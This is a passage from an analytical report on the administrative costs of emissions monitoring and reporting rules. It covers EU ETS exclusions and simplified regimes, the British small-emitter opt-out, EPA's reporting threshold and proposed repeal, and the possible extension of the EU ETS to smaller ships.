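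Now take a power station that emits 600,000 tonnes a year from natural gas and measures the gas to within 2.5%. Tier 4 requires 1.5%. New metering would cost 300,000 euros, last ten years and need 10,000 euros of maintenance a year, for an annual cost of 40,000 euros. The improvement factor is 1% of 600,000 tonnes, or 6,000 tonnes, and the benefit is 480,000 euros. The power station has to install the new metering, and would have to do so even if it cost ten times as much. (The costs and site sizes in both examples are the author's own.)

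In both cases the improvement is worth 80 cents for each tonne the site emits, so it is reasonable only at sites whose emissions in tonnes exceed its annual cost divided by 0.80. The more frequent calibration would be reasonable above 6,250 tonnes, and the new metering above 50,000. Required spending on accuracy therefore rises with emissions, and the regulator does not need to set a separate size threshold for each measure.

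If the required tier would be unreasonably expensive for one of a site's main fuels, an installation emitting more than 500,000 tonnes may use the tier one level below it, and a smaller installation may go down up to two levels. The regulator can allow even lower tiers for a limited time if the operator submits an improvement plan. Low-emission sites rarely need to show that a tier would be unreasonably expensive, because Article 47 already lets them use tier 1 without giving reasons.

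Operators can't use the test to avoid all spending. Improvements costing up to a total of 4,000 euros a year, or 1,000 euros for a low-emission installation, never count as unreasonable. For a 1% improvement, the 1,000-euro limit exceeds the calculated benefit only at sites emitting less than 1,250 tonnes a year (own calculation), so these sites could have to pay slightly more than that benefit.

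The reference price was 20 euros until an amendment in 2023 raised it to 80. At the old price, the calibration in the example would have been reasonable only above 25,000 tonnes. The increase brought the rule closer to the market price of allowances, but also made many more improvements compulsory for medium-sized sites.

The formula probably overvalues accuracy because it counts every tonne of uncertainty as a tonne the company failed to pay for. A meter that reads too high as often as too low causes no loss of allowances on average, so making it more precise does little for the climate. The formula is a better guide for meters that consistently read low. Its great advantage is that an operator can predict the result before spending anything on consultants.

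### Removing installations from the system

Article 27 of the ETS Directive, the law that created the EU ETS, lets governments exclude sites from it if they emitted less than 25,000 tonnes in each of the previous three years. Sites that burn fuel must also have a rated thermal input below 35 megawatts. The government has to apply other measures that do as much to cut emissions, such as a carbon tax or an emissions target. Britain chose the target. Governments can also exclude hospitals that take equivalent measures.

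The limit on capacity protects against sudden growth. A 35-megawatt gas boiler running all year would emit about 62,000 tonnes, so one below 25,000 tonnes is using less than half of its capacity. A 200-megawatt reserve plant could also stay below 25,000 tonnes in a quiet year, but might emit ten times as much in a busy one. (Own calculations, at 0.2 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour of gas.)

Article 27a, which governments have been able to use since 2021, sets a lower limit. A government can exclude sites that emitted less than 2,500 tonnes in each of the previous three years without imposing equivalent measures, as long as it has simplified monitoring that would show if a site reached the limit. It can also exclude reserve and backup units that run for no more than 300 hours a year. This covers the seldom-used boilers that helped bring so many small sites into the EU ETS.

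Governments notify the European Commission of exclusions under Article 27 every five years. An excluded installation has to return to the EU ETS if it exceeds its limit in any calendar year, without the exception for a single unusual year that Article 47 gives sites under simplified monitoring.

In 2024, 15 countries used these exclusions. The 621 excluded installations emitted about 3.5 million tonnes, or roughly 5,600 tonnes each (own calculation). Their total was equal to 0.3% of emissions from the installations that were not excluded. If each had emitted 2,500 tonnes, the total would have been less than 1.6 million, so Article 27 probably accounts for more than half of the excluded emissions.

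Another four installations returned to the EU ETS that year because they had exceeded the threshold, so some governments do notice when an excluded site grows. That count leaves out any sites that grew without anyone noticing, and their number depends on how good the simplified monitoring is.

### Is exclusion worth it?

The difference between Articles 27 and 27a makes economic sense. Take the saving of 7,000 euros a year that Betz and colleagues assumed and the net gain of 40 euros a tonne from the earlier example. At those values, the carbon price has to make a site cut 175 tonnes a year to justify keeping it in the system. The required cut depends on the site's size (own calculations):

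| Annual emissions (tonnes) | Cut needed to justify keeping the site in |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7% |
| 5,600 | 3% |
| 25,000 | 0.7% |

A carbon price may well not lead a site emitting 2,500 tonnes to cut its emissions by 7%, so excluding it without conditions is reasonable. Almost any cut would justify keeping a 25,000-tonne site in the system, which is a good argument for requiring equivalent measures before a government excludes it. These figures are rough. The saving under Article 27a should exceed 7,000 euros because the remaining monitoring can be very light, and this would strengthen the case for excluding the smallest sites.

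### Why many governments exclude no one

Half of the 30 participating countries with active operators (counting Northern Ireland) excluded no installations in 2024. The European Commission's figures for that year do not include the governments' reasons, but the rules suggest several.

Designing equivalent measures is a fixed cost for the government, just as a monitoring plan is for a company. A country with a dozen small sites would have to write a separate policy, defend it to the European Commission and check compliance to save perhaps 84,000 euros a year, at 7,000 euros per site (own calculation). The cost per site would be much lower in a country with several hundred small sites.

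Excluded sites still have to monitor their emissions, so exclusion may save them little, and Article 47 has reduced that saving further by making it cheaper to stay in the system.

These reasons explain why a government might avoid Article 27, but not why it would ignore Article 27a, which requires no equivalent measures. One possible explanation is that some companies want to stay in the EU ETS. An installation in the system may receive free allowances, which it would lose if excluded. It can sell any it doesn't need, and these could be worth more than it spends on MRV.

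The EU already recognises that some companies prefer to stay in the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), as amended, lets a site choose to stay until the end of the current five-year period or the next one if it entered because its equipment exceeded 20 megawatts and later dropped below that limit by changing its production to cut emissions. Without this option, a company that replaced its gas boilers with electric ones could lose its free allowances.

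### Aircraft operators

An airline normally measures the fuel it burns on each flight and hires a verifier to check the total. This is a heavy burden for a company that has one or two business jets and flies into Europe a few times a year.

EU rules treat an aircraft operator as a small emitter if it emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year or makes fewer than 243 flights in each of three consecutive four-month periods. In 2024, 168 of the 393 operators in the EU ETS (43%) qualified. They included 98% of the 111 non-commercial operators, such as owners of private jets, but only about a fifth of the 282 commercial ones (own calculation). Even if each of the 168 had emitted 25,000 tonnes, they would have produced only 7% of the system's aviation emissions (own calculation).

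Small emitters can estimate their fuel use with a tool from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The process has four steps:

1. The operator, or Eurocontrol itself, lists the flights and the type of aircraft used for each.
2. The distance of each flight is the shortest route between the two airports plus a fixed 95 kilometres for detours and manoeuvring.
3. The tool estimates the fuel burned from the typical consumption of that aircraft type over that distance.
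4. Multiplying the fuel by its emission factor gives the CO2.

If an operator emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year in total, or less than 3,000 tonnes on flights within Europe, its emissions count as verified when Eurocontrol fills the tool with its own flight data. The operator doesn't need to hire a verifier, because Eurocontrol is independent and has no interest in making emissions look low.

The approach is much simpler than the one in Article 47, under which the operator still supplies the data and pays someone to check it. It works because every flight passes through air traffic control, whereas no public body records how much gas each boiler burns.

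The tool also weakens the incentive to save fuel. A pilot who flies more slowly or carries less weight burns less fuel, but the estimate stays the same because it uses typical consumption. The operator can lower its estimated emissions by flying less or changing aircraft, or go back to measuring its own fuel. The weaker incentive is probably acceptable for a small group of operators, but it would be a serious flaw in a system that covered large airlines.

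Fees can also offset part of the saving. Twelve countries charged aircraft operators to approve a monitoring plan in 2024, and the fee ranged from 2.35 euros in Poland to 4,700 euros in Iceland. In Iceland, an operator emitting 1,000 tonnes would pay 4.70 euros a tonne (own calculation). However, the fee applies only when an operator submits a new plan.

The EU has taken a similar approach to the climate effects of flying other than CO2, such as those of condensation trails, which aircraft operators have also had to report since 2025. Calculating these effects requires information about the weather along each route. The European Commission provides an IT system that automates as much of the monitoring, reporting and verification as possible, and small emitters can use a simpler method that needs only basic weather data. The public pays to build this shared system once. If every operator had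 to develop its own, the total cost would be several hundred times as high.

### The July 2026 proposal

On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to the rules for aviation and installations in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The changes are not yet law. Parliament will decide on an equal footing with the Council, which represents national governments, according to Parliament's summary of the proposal, *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026). The three institutions aim to agree in the first quarter of 2027.

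For aviation, the proposal would set a single emissions threshold for commercial and non-commercial operators. At present, commercial operators can be exempt from the EU ETS if they emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year or make few flights, while the limit for non-commercial operators is 1,000 tonnes. A single threshold would be fairer, since a business jet causes the same emissions whether its owner or a charter company operates it.

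The change would bring more business flights under the EU ETS, but the European Commission would also raise the threshold for simplified treatment. Newly covered operators and more of the existing small ones could use simplified monitoring and reporting and would not need verification. Operators that would have to surrender very few allowances would stay outside the system.

Installations would see less relief. The European Commission acknowledges that several of its measures for them generally don't simplify the rules, because they extend the system to more activities, including the incineration of household waste. It also wants to make free allowances conditional on investment in cutting emissions. From 2031, companies would receive 80% of their free allowances after submitting an investment plan that a verifier had checked and the regulator had approved. They would receive the remaining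 20% only after a verifier confirmed that they had made the investment and that it had cut emissions significantly.

This would add to the paperwork for free allowances, which already accounts for a large part of Dutch administrative costs, and for a small site it could easily outweigh any saving from simpler monitoring. The European Commission accepts that the new conditions would add administrative work, but argues that governments should weigh this against the environmental benefit and the value of the free allowances. That comparison is likely to favour large factories, because an investment plan is another cost that varies little with a site's size.

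The available estimates don't settle how much companies would gain or lose overall. In its discussion of simplification, the European Commission expects shipping companies to save 10% to 20% of their annual MRV costs, but it gives no comparable figure for installations or aircraft operators. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, found that an earlier draft had not sufficiently quantified the costs and benefits of the EU ETS. The Commission then added further evidence, including a table of costs and benefits.

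The proposal would leave the 20-megawatt entry threshold for installations unchanged. The European Commission considered lowering it to bring in more small sites, but concluded that this would be disproportionate because a second trading system, ETS2, will cover most of the relevant emissions. ETS2 will apply to fuel used in buildings, road transport and small industry, and should be fully operational in 2028.

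Like the Swedish carbon tax, ETS2 places the duty on fuel suppliers, who must monitor emissions and surrender allowances. Many will be authorised warehouse keepers that already pay fuel duties. ETS2 will also cover fuel burned at installations that governments have excluded under Article 27a. From 2028, the owner of an excluded boiler emitting 2,000 tonnes a year should therefore face a carbon price through the gas bill, while the supplier does the reporting. That would largely remove the main objection to excluding very small sites, which is that they lose their financial reason to cut emissions.

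## The British opt-out for small emitters

The British government let small sites leave the EU ETS in 2013 and commissioned surveys of companies' administrative costs before and after. The surveys and the government's own forecasts cover one set of lighter rules from the original complaint to the measured saving.

### Costs in 2009

King, Pye and Davison (2010), in *Assessing the cost to UK operators of compliance*, asked all of the roughly 900 British installations in the EU ETS to report their costs for 2009. The responses covered 178 installations, or 20%. Respondents reported the hours and money they spent on each task and how much of the work they would have done anyway.

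The average cost per installation was £21,000, including regulators' fees and one-off costs. A few refineries and large power stations pulled up this average. The median was about £11,000, and 80% of installations spent less than £15,000. Across all British installations, the cost was £0.07 per tonne.

Small emitters, those below 25,000 tonnes a year, made up nearly 60% of installations. They bore about 20% of the administrative burden and produced about 2% of the emissions. Dividing each group's share of the cost by its share of the emissions gives its relative cost per tonne (own calculation):

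- small emitters: 20% ÷ 2% = 10
- all other installations: 80% ÷ 98% = 0.82
- ratio: 10 ÷ 0.82 = about 12

A tonne from a small emitter therefore cost about 12 times as much to administer as a tonne from a larger one. Because the small emitters' share of emissions is rounded, the ratio could range from 10, if their true share was 2.5%, to 16, if it was 1.5%. The 20% cost share excludes fees and one-off costs. With these included, small emitters spent about £10,000 each, which implies roughly 30% of the national total and a ratio of about 21 (own calculations).

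Verification and the regulator's annual fee made up more than 80% of small emitters' costs. For the largest sites, the main expense was gathering emissions data, especially sampling and analysing fuel. Simpler monitoring would have saved a typical small British site very little, but dropping the verifier would have removed one of its two biggest costs. Twenty respondents complained about annual verification. Some suggested that operators could verify their own reports while someone audited a sample of them, but EU rules did not allow this for sites inside the system.

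### How the opt-out worked

The Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) first considered using an existing policy to meet Article 27's condition of equivalent measures. One option, an energy-efficiency scheme that charged for all emissions, would have cost an average hospital £65,000 more in 2013 than the EU ETS, which gives hospitals some allowances free. DECC instead built a simplified version of the EU ETS. *EU ETS Small Emitter and Hospital Phase III Opt-Out* (2012), DECC's assessment of the policy's costs and benefits, describes this version.

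Joining was voluntary. Of the 320 installations that showed they were eligible, 243 joined, including 71 in the National Health Service. The 243 made up 24% of British installations but produced 0.8% of the emissions.

Each site received an annual emissions target and no longer had to hold or surrender allowances. Nearly all sites (231) chose a target based on their average emissions from 2008 to 2010. This target fell each year by 1.74% of that baseline, in line with the EU cap. It was 5.2% below the baseline in 2013 and, by our calculation, 17.4% below it in 2020. The other 12 sites chose a target equal to the free allowances they would have received.

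A site that exceeded its target paid the price of an EU allowance for each excess tonne. For example, a site with a baseline of 10,000 tonnes had a 2013 target of 9,478 tonnes. If it emitted 10,000 tonnes that year, it owed a penalty on 522 tonnes. At £6.70 a tonne, the average price DECC expected for 2013 to 2020, the penalty was about £3,500 (own calculation). It worked as a carbon price and was far lower than the EU's fine of 100 euros for each missing allowance. But a site below its target had nothing to sell, so it had no financial reason to cut its emissions further.

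Operators also no longer needed an accredited verifier. They vouched for their own figures, which British regulators call self-verification, and the regulator checked some of the reports. The regulator was to audit each site at least twice in eight years, more often if a report looked risky, and every year if the site emitted more than 20,000 tonnes. At the minimum rate, the 243 sites would need about 61 audits a year instead of 243 verifications (own calculation).

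Sites otherwise kept their permits and went on monitoring and reporting under EU rules, with slightly easier treatment of very small sources. DECC expected each site to save £2,800 a year, all of it on verification. That was about a third of the £8,200 it estimated a small emitter spent each year before fees.

### A gain for business and a loss for the country

DECC published two assessments of the opt-out under the same title in 2012, a consultation version dated 21 May and a final version dated 23 October. The final version lowered the estimated gain for business from £81.6 million to £39.2 million, mainly because DECC now expected much cheaper allowances. In both versions, DECC found that the country as a whole would lose, by £29.1 million in the May version and £33.0 million in the October one.

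These totals are net present values, which add up costs and benefits over eight years and give less weight to later ones. The October figures break down as follows (in millions of pounds, at 2012 prices):

| Change | Effect on business | Effect on the country |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | +4.7 | +4.7 |
| No allowances to buy | +42.0 | +42.0 |
| Penalties for exceeding targets | −7.8 | 0 (the government receives them) |
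| Less spending on cutting emissions | +0.4 | Not included in the total |
| Lost revenue from allowance auctions | – | −2.6 |
| Extra emissions cuts elsewhere in Britain | – | −77.1 |
| Total (rounded) | +39.2 | −33.0 |

Most of the gain for business came from replacing allowances with a fairly generous target, and only 12% came from lower administrative costs (own calculation).

The large cost to the country came from how the EU divided up its climate targets. Emissions outside the EU ETS, such as those from transport, homes and farms, counted towards a separate national target. When small sites left the EU ETS, Britain's national target loosened by 14.6 million tonnes over eight years, but DECC expected the sites to emit 15.9 million. Britain would have to cut the remaining 1.3 million tonnes or so elsewhere, at an average of £62 a tonne. Inside the EU ETS, the sites could have covered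 their excess emissions with allowances at about a tenth of that price.

The loss could have been much larger. If Britain did not adjust its own legally binding carbon budgets to match the EU's targets, the extra cuts would cost £336 million. DECC thought this less likely and left it out of its central estimate.

On DECC's figures, dropping the verifier was still worthwhile. DECC expected the carbon price to make these sites cut their emissions by only 70,000 tonnes in eight years, or about 36 tonnes per site per year. Even if the opt-out lost all of those cuts, the £2,800 saved on verification works out at about £78 for each tonne (own calculations), more than the £62 it would cost to cut a tonne elsewhere. The loss came from moving the sites' emissions into a part of the economy where cuts were expensive.

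A later assessment supports this reading. *EU ETS Article 27 and Article 27a Schemes for Phase IV* (2019), by the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which had taken over climate policy, estimated that offering opt-outs from 2021 to 2030 would bring the country a net benefit of £164.3 million. Sites would save £164.8 million on allowances and £23.8 million on administration, while the government would lose £16.0 million in auction revenue. The cost of extra cuts elsewhere fell to £8.3 million, all of it for the very smallest sites. BEIS assumed no such cost for the others because opted-out sites had collectively stayed within their targets since 2013.

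The change from a loss to a gain therefore had little to do with paperwork. Both assessments also count the money saved on allowances as a national benefit. That makes sense for Britain if the sellers are abroad, but for Europe as a whole the saving mostly moves money from one company to another.

### What companies spent in 2014

The government commissioned a second survey, covering costs in 2014, to estimate the actual saving. *Assessment of Costs to UK Participants of Compliance with Phase III* (Talbot, 2016) reports results for 186 of the 763 installations in the full EU ETS and 62 of the 229 then in the opt-out.

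| Average per installation (pounds) | Main scheme | Opt-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 7,048 | 2,810 | 4,238 |
| Outside services | 9,871 | 725 | 9,146 |
| Other, such as software and meters | 764 | 336 | 428 |
| Regulators' fees | 2,886 | 2,676 | 210 |
| Annual total (own calculation) | 20,569 | 6,547 | 14,022 |
| One-off set-up costs | 13,170 | 6,177 | 6,993 |

Outside services account for about two-thirds of the annual difference in cost. The end of compulsory verification explains about a third of the gap in outside services (own calculation), since verification cost main-scheme sites only £3,925 on average, of which 75% went to outside providers. Much of the rest arose because the main scheme includes refineries, power stations and offshore platforms, which hire specialists to monitor complicated equipment.

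About half of main-scheme sites' monitoring costs came from minor sources that together produced less than 2% of a site's emissions, often because someone had to collect the readings by hand. Talbot recommends exempting these sources, which would help large sites as well as small ones.

Fees hardly differed between the two groups. In the opt-out they made up 41% of the annual total (own calculation), so any further relief for these sites would have to include the fees. Operators also spent an average of £3,135 on understanding the opt-out's rules and working out whether they applied, more than the £2,800 DECC had expected them to save in a year. DECC had assumed this cost would be small.

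### How much of the saving came from the rules

A fairer comparison uses sites of similar size. Talbot calculated total costs up to the end of the first year, including set-up, for operators with a single installation:

| Group | Installations in sample | Average first-year cost (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 21 | 13,214 |
| Main scheme, under 25,000 tonnes | 18 | 17,752 |
| Main scheme, 25,000 to 50,000 tonnes | 9 | 18,449 |

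Opted-out sites spent about £4,500 less than main-scheme sites emitting under 25,000 tonnes. Across all installations the first-year gap was about £21,000, so comparing sites of similar size removes roughly four-fifths of it (own calculations). The remaining difference is not statistically significant, because the samples are small and costs vary widely.

Operators also chose whether to opt out, which could bias even this comparison. A hospital with two gas boilers had good reason to leave the EU ETS, while a few operators told Talbot that they stayed to keep their free allowances or because they were close to the 25,000-tonne limit. Others could not leave, for example because their equipment was too powerful. If the simplest sites were the most likely to opt out, the group that left would have spent less under any rules.

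Talbot has some evidence against this explanation. When the researchers excluded tasks that only the main scheme requires, such as verification, the average cost for sites between 25,000 and 50,000 tonnes fell to £13,817, almost the same as in the opt-out. If opted-out sites were much simpler to run, they should also have spent less on the tasks both groups had to do. But the test included only nine main-scheme sites, all above the size limit, so it is suggestive at best.

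We can also compare small emitters' costs over time. Based on the 2009 survey, DECC put a small emitter's cost at about £7,600 a year before fees. In 2014, opted-out sites spent £3,871, about half as much. This comparison has a similar weakness, since the 2009 figure includes small sites that later stayed in the main scheme. The two surveys may also have valued staff time differently.

The cost of the abolished tasks is probably the best guide to what the rules saved. Verification cost a small emitter about £2,800 a year, and main-scheme sites spent an average of £617 on surrendering and trading allowances, for a total of about £3,400 (own calculation). The rules therefore probably saved each site between £3,000 and £4,500 a year. That is a useful sum for a small site, but far less than the £14,000 gap between the two schemes.

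Many operators didn't notice the saving. Seven operators in the opt-out said it had reduced their administrative burden, while nine said it had made no difference. A few still chose to pay for verification.

Small sites in the opt-out still had much higher costs per tonne than large emitters. Their first-year costs averaged £2.19 a tonne, compared with £2.83 for small sites in the main scheme and £0.03 for sites emitting more than 500,000 tonnes.

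### The two British opt-outs since 2021

Britain started its own emissions trading system, the UK ETS, in January 2021 (power stations in Northern Ireland stayed in the EU's). It kept the opt-out for hospitals and small emitters and added a separate status for "ultra-small" emitters, those emitting less than 2,500 tonnes a year. The government had drawn up both for the EU ETS before Britain left the system. The business and energy department, BEIS, expected about 70% of eligible small emitters and 95% of ultra-small ones to opt out.

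The rules for small emitters changed little. SEPA, Scotland's environmental regulator, wrote its *Summary of Key Monitoring and Reporting Requirements* before the UK ETS began. The guide says operators can either verify their own annual report or hire an accredited verifier. The regulator audits only those that verify their own. This choice is sensible because an operator that already pays a verifier for other reasons can avoid a second check.

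Ultra-small emitters have no target and don't submit annual reports, but they need an approved monitoring plan and independent verification of their entry data. After five years, they must confirm that they still qualify. A site that exceeds the limit moves into the small-emitter scheme if it is eligible and has applied, and otherwise into full emissions trading.

Ultra-small status has no limit on the power of a site's equipment, so a large boiler that seldom runs can qualify. However, BEIS was reluctant to exempt backup units based on their running hours, which Article 27a also allows. It worried that large emissions could leave the system and that the law did not clearly define a backup unit.

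### Can regulators trust self-verified reports?

Talbot measured costs but not the accuracy of reports, so the saving could have come with more errors. That accuracy also matters for the 2019 assessment. BEIS relied on the finding that opted-out sites had stayed within their targets, and most of the evidence for it presumably came from reports that no outside verifier had checked.

The temptation to cheat depends on where a site stands. One that is comfortably below its target gains nothing by underreporting. The site in the earlier example, which was 522 tonnes over, could avoid a £3,500 penalty by hiding the excess. If the regulator audits it one year in four, always finds the error and recovers the unpaid penalty, cheating pays on average unless there is an additional fine of at least three times that amount:

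minimum fine = amount saved × (1 − chance of an audit) ÷ chance of an audit

Here that is £3,500 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or £10,500 (own calculation). If an audit also uncovered errors from earlier years, a smaller fine would be enough. Random audits can therefore replace annual verification only if fines for misreporting are much larger than the carbon price a site would avoid.

Honest mistakes are probably the greater risk at a hospital or a brickworks, and fines do little to prevent them. But the 243 sites together emitted only about 2 million tonnes a year. Even if all of them underreported by 5%, the missing 100,000 tonnes would be about 0.04% of the emissions that the EU ETS covered in Britain in 2008 (own calculation).

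Regulators could cheaply test the accuracy of self-verified reports by comparing the errors they find in audits with the errors verifiers correct at similar sites. BEIS committed the government to reviewing the opt-outs by 2025, and this comparison would help that review more than another survey of costs.

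## Choosing a threshold: American facilities, ships and importers

The British opt-outs took their size limits largely from EU law. Regulators setting such a limit must weigh the emissions it covers against the number of companies that must do the paperwork. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose 25,000 tonnes of emissions a year for factories and power stations. The EU chose 5,000 gross tonnage for ships and 50 tonnes of goods a year for importers. The European Commission now wants to lower the limit for some ships, even though small ships still appear to cost several times more to regulate per tonne than large ones.

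### The cost of one more tonne

The average cost per tonne is a poor guide to where a threshold belongs, because large emitters dominate it. A regulator that is thinking of lowering a threshold needs to know what the additional tonnes would cost:

extra cost per extra tonne = extra administrative cost ÷ extra emissions covered

Even without detailed data, a regulator can work out a range for the cost of each extra tonne that a lower threshold covers. Every newly covered company emits between the new threshold and the old one. If each spends F a year on compliance, the cost per extra tonne must lie between F divided by the old threshold and F divided by the new one.

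The same arithmetic can be used to infer from a threshold how much the regulator values coverage. Including a company exactly at a threshold of T tonnes costs F/T per tonne, so a regulator that sets the threshold there implies that covering one more tonne is worth about that much.

### Why EPA chose 25,000 tonnes

EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009) created the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. The rule requires sources above a threshold to monitor and report their emissions, but it doesn't put a price on them or require anyone to cut them. Companies certify their own reports and EPA checks them, so no one has to pay an outside verifier.

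For the draft rule, EPA compared thresholds of 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year. At 25,000 tonnes, it expected 13,205 sources to report, with combined emissions of about 3.87 billion tonnes in 2006, according to Industrial Info Resources' *EPA Wades Through Comments on Its Draft Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule*. EPA estimated the first-year cost to the private sector at about 160 million dollars. That is roughly 12,100 dollars per source, or 4 cents per tonne (own calculations).

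If every source cost 12,100 dollars, each step down in the threshold would have had the following price (own calculations):

| Threshold lowered | Extra cost per extra tonne (dollars) |
|---|---|
| From 100,000 to 25,000 tonnes | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| From 25,000 to 10,000 tonnes | 0.48 to 1.21 |
| From 10,000 to 1,000 tonnes | 1.21 to 12.10 |

Each extra tonne covered by lowering the threshold from 25,000 to 10,000 tonnes would have cost about 12 to 29 times the average. The table probably overstates this, because small sources tend to have simpler equipment and spend less than the average. But even at half the cost per source, the extra tonnes would have cost 6 to 15 times the average. EPA's own analysis also found that lower thresholds would have raised first-year costs significantly while only marginally increasing the share of emissions covered.

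This is a good argument against 10,000 tonnes, but it doesn't prove that 25,000 was right, since a threshold of 100,000 would have been even cheaper per tonne. A reporting rule produces only information, which has no market price, unlike the emissions cuts in a carbon market. By stopping at 25,000, EPA in effect valued knowing about one more tonne at about 48 cents. That seems reasonable if governments later use the data to design policies worth tens of dollars a tonne, but too high if they never use it.

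EPA also said that the draft rule would cover 85% to 90% of American greenhouse gas emissions. The 3.87 billion tonnes are only about 55% of the roughly 7 billion that the country emitted in 2006 (own calculation). Most of the difference comes from fuel suppliers, which must report on the petrol and gas that drivers and households burn. Including them raised coverage by 30 percentage points or more, which is more than any lower threshold for factories could have done. The choice of who reports also mattered more than the size limit in the Swedish carbon tax.

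### When a facility may stop reporting

A facility that has reached the threshold cannot leave the program the first time its emissions fall. It may stop reporting after

- five years in a row below 25,000 tonnes,
- three years in a row below 15,000 tonnes, or
- closing all the operations that the rule covers.

The operator has to notify EPA and, if emissions fell, explain why. If emissions reach 25,000 tonnes again in any later year, the facility must resume reporting.

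Suppose a paper mill that emits 30,000 tonnes a year replaces a coal boiler with a gas one. It has to report for five more years if its emissions fall to 20,000 tonnes, but only three if they fall to 12,000. The shorter period makes sense because a mill emitting 12,000 tonnes is much less likely to exceed the threshold again.

The waiting period keeps facilities from moving in and out of the program with every mild winter, which would leave gaps in the data and obscure trends. It also removes most of the incentive to hold emissions at 24,900 tonnes for a single year. However, sites whose emissions have dropped for good must keep paying to report. At 12,100 dollars a year, the mill would spend about 60,000 dollars on reports that a new mill of the same size would not have to file (own calculation). The actual cost would probably be lower, since first-year costs include learning the rules.

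The EU's exception for low-emission installations with one unusually high year spares small companies a temporary burden, while the American waiting period is there to protect the data.

### The proposal to end most of the program

In September 2025 EPA proposed to permanently end the program's duties for 46 source categories, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Most large facilities, all suppliers of fuel and industrial gases, and sites that inject CO2 underground would no longer have to report, according to NTD's *EPA Moves to Repeal Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reporting Rules*. Only parts of the oil and gas industry would stay in the program, and EPA would suspend their duties until 2034.

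EPA estimated that companies would save up to 2.4 billion dollars. About 8,200 large emitters report each year, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). If the full 2.4 billion were spread evenly over these emitters and over ten years, each would save about 29,000 dollars a year (own calculation). That is more than twice the 2009 estimate of the cost per source, without adjusting for inflation.

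If the aim were only to reduce the burden, raising the threshold would do so with less loss of data than ending the program. On the 2009 figures, a threshold of 100,000 tonnes would save between 12 and 48 cents for each tonne no longer reported. Ending the program would save an average of 4 cents a tonne, because it would also drop the largest emitters, whose reports cost the least per tonne to collect.

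EPA argues for repeal both because of the cost of reporting and because, in its view, collecting certain emissions data serves no purpose under the law, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). If the data have no value, collecting them isn't worth the cost at any threshold, so the dispute is mainly about what the reports are good for.

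Some of the companies that would save money under the proposed repeal asked EPA to keep all or part of the program. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal. They were concerned about investment in carbon capture and the competitiveness of American energy exports. The Carbon Capture Coalition, whose members include environmental organisations and unions, pointed out that companies need parts of the program to claim a federal tax credit for storing CO2. It said the repeal would endanger billions of dollars of investment.

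This is the strongest objection because it rests on a concrete use for the data. A company that stores CO2 for a tax credit needs an accepted way to prove it. If the federal programme ended, someone would have to design a replacement, which would cancel part of the saving.

By early November 2026 EPA had not finalised the repeal. In February it moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October 2026. The National Association of Manufacturers had requested that delay, according to its *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future* (2026). On 14 October EPA postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, without first asking for comments. It said it needed more time to consider over 50,000 comments on the repeal and could not get its electronic reporting tool ready in time. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity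 Project challenged the second delay in court on 22 October.

Reports on 2026 emissions are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after the reports for 2025. The National Law Review advises companies to keep collecting data in the meantime. Most of the work therefore continues even though no report has come due yet, so the delays have probably saved companies little.

State rules would further reduce the savings from repeal. Colorado used to rely on EPA's reporting tool and has now written its own forms. Washington has lowered its threshold for electric power companies from 10,000 tonnes to anything above zero, starting with 2027 emissions. California and New York have their own reporting programmes, though New York has delayed enforcement and faces a lawsuit. A company with plants in several states could have to fill in a different form for each instead of one federal report.

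### Ships between 400 and 5,000 gross tonnage

The EU ETS has covered ships of 5,000 gross tonnage and above since 2024. Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight or emissions. Shipowners surrender allowances for all emissions at EU ports and on voyages between them, and for half of the emissions on voyages between the EU and elsewhere.

In 2025 the European Commission examined the vessels of 400 to 5,000 gross tonnage that this threshold leaves out. They made up 43% of ships but only 9% of emissions, and regulating them would cost about seven times as much relative to the emissions covered. The shares alone nearly reproduce that ratio. If every ship costs the same to monitor, the calculation used above for small British emitters gives (own calculation):

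- small ships: 43% ÷ 9% = 4.8
- large ships: 57% ÷ 91% = 0.63
- ratio: 4.8 ÷ 0.63 = about 7.6

Including all the small ships would have meant regulating 75% more ships to cover about 10% more emissions (own calculations). On these figures, leaving them out looks right.

In July 2026 the European Commission nevertheless proposed to bring some of them in. Geoserves (2026), a consultancy, sets out the dates for each type of ship:

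| Ships of 400 to 4,999 gross tonnage | Monitoring and reporting | Surrendering allowances |
|---|---|---|
| General cargo ships | Since 2025 | From 2031 |
| Tankers and gas carriers | From 2029 | From 2031 |
| Passenger ships and ferries that carry vehicles | From 2029 | Not included; the Commission would report on this by the end of 2031 |

Passenger ships would therefore have to monitor their emissions but not pay for them. The proposal also covers offshore vessels, such as those that lay cables or supply oil platforms, by treating their work sites as ports of call.

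### What changed the balance

The July proposal estimates that ships of 400 to 5,000 gross tonnage emit about 15% as much as the ships already covered. This is about 13% of the combined total, compared with 9% in the earlier assessment. If the smaller ships' share of all ships stays at 43%, the higher estimate lowers the cost ratio from 7.6 to about 5 (own calculations). The two estimates may not be directly comparable, because they may cover different voyages or ship types.

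The cost of compliance should also fall. Shipping companies now report much of the same information twice, once for the EU ETS and once for FuelEU Maritime, a law that limits the greenhouse gas intensity of the energy ships use. The European Parliament's *Maritime transport* (2026), a summary of a companion proposal, describes a single system with one monitoring plan and one workflow for both. The Commission's expected saving of 10% to 20% would lower the cost of covering the extra tonnes. Large ships would benefit as well, so the cost of covering small ships relative to large ones wouldn't fall.

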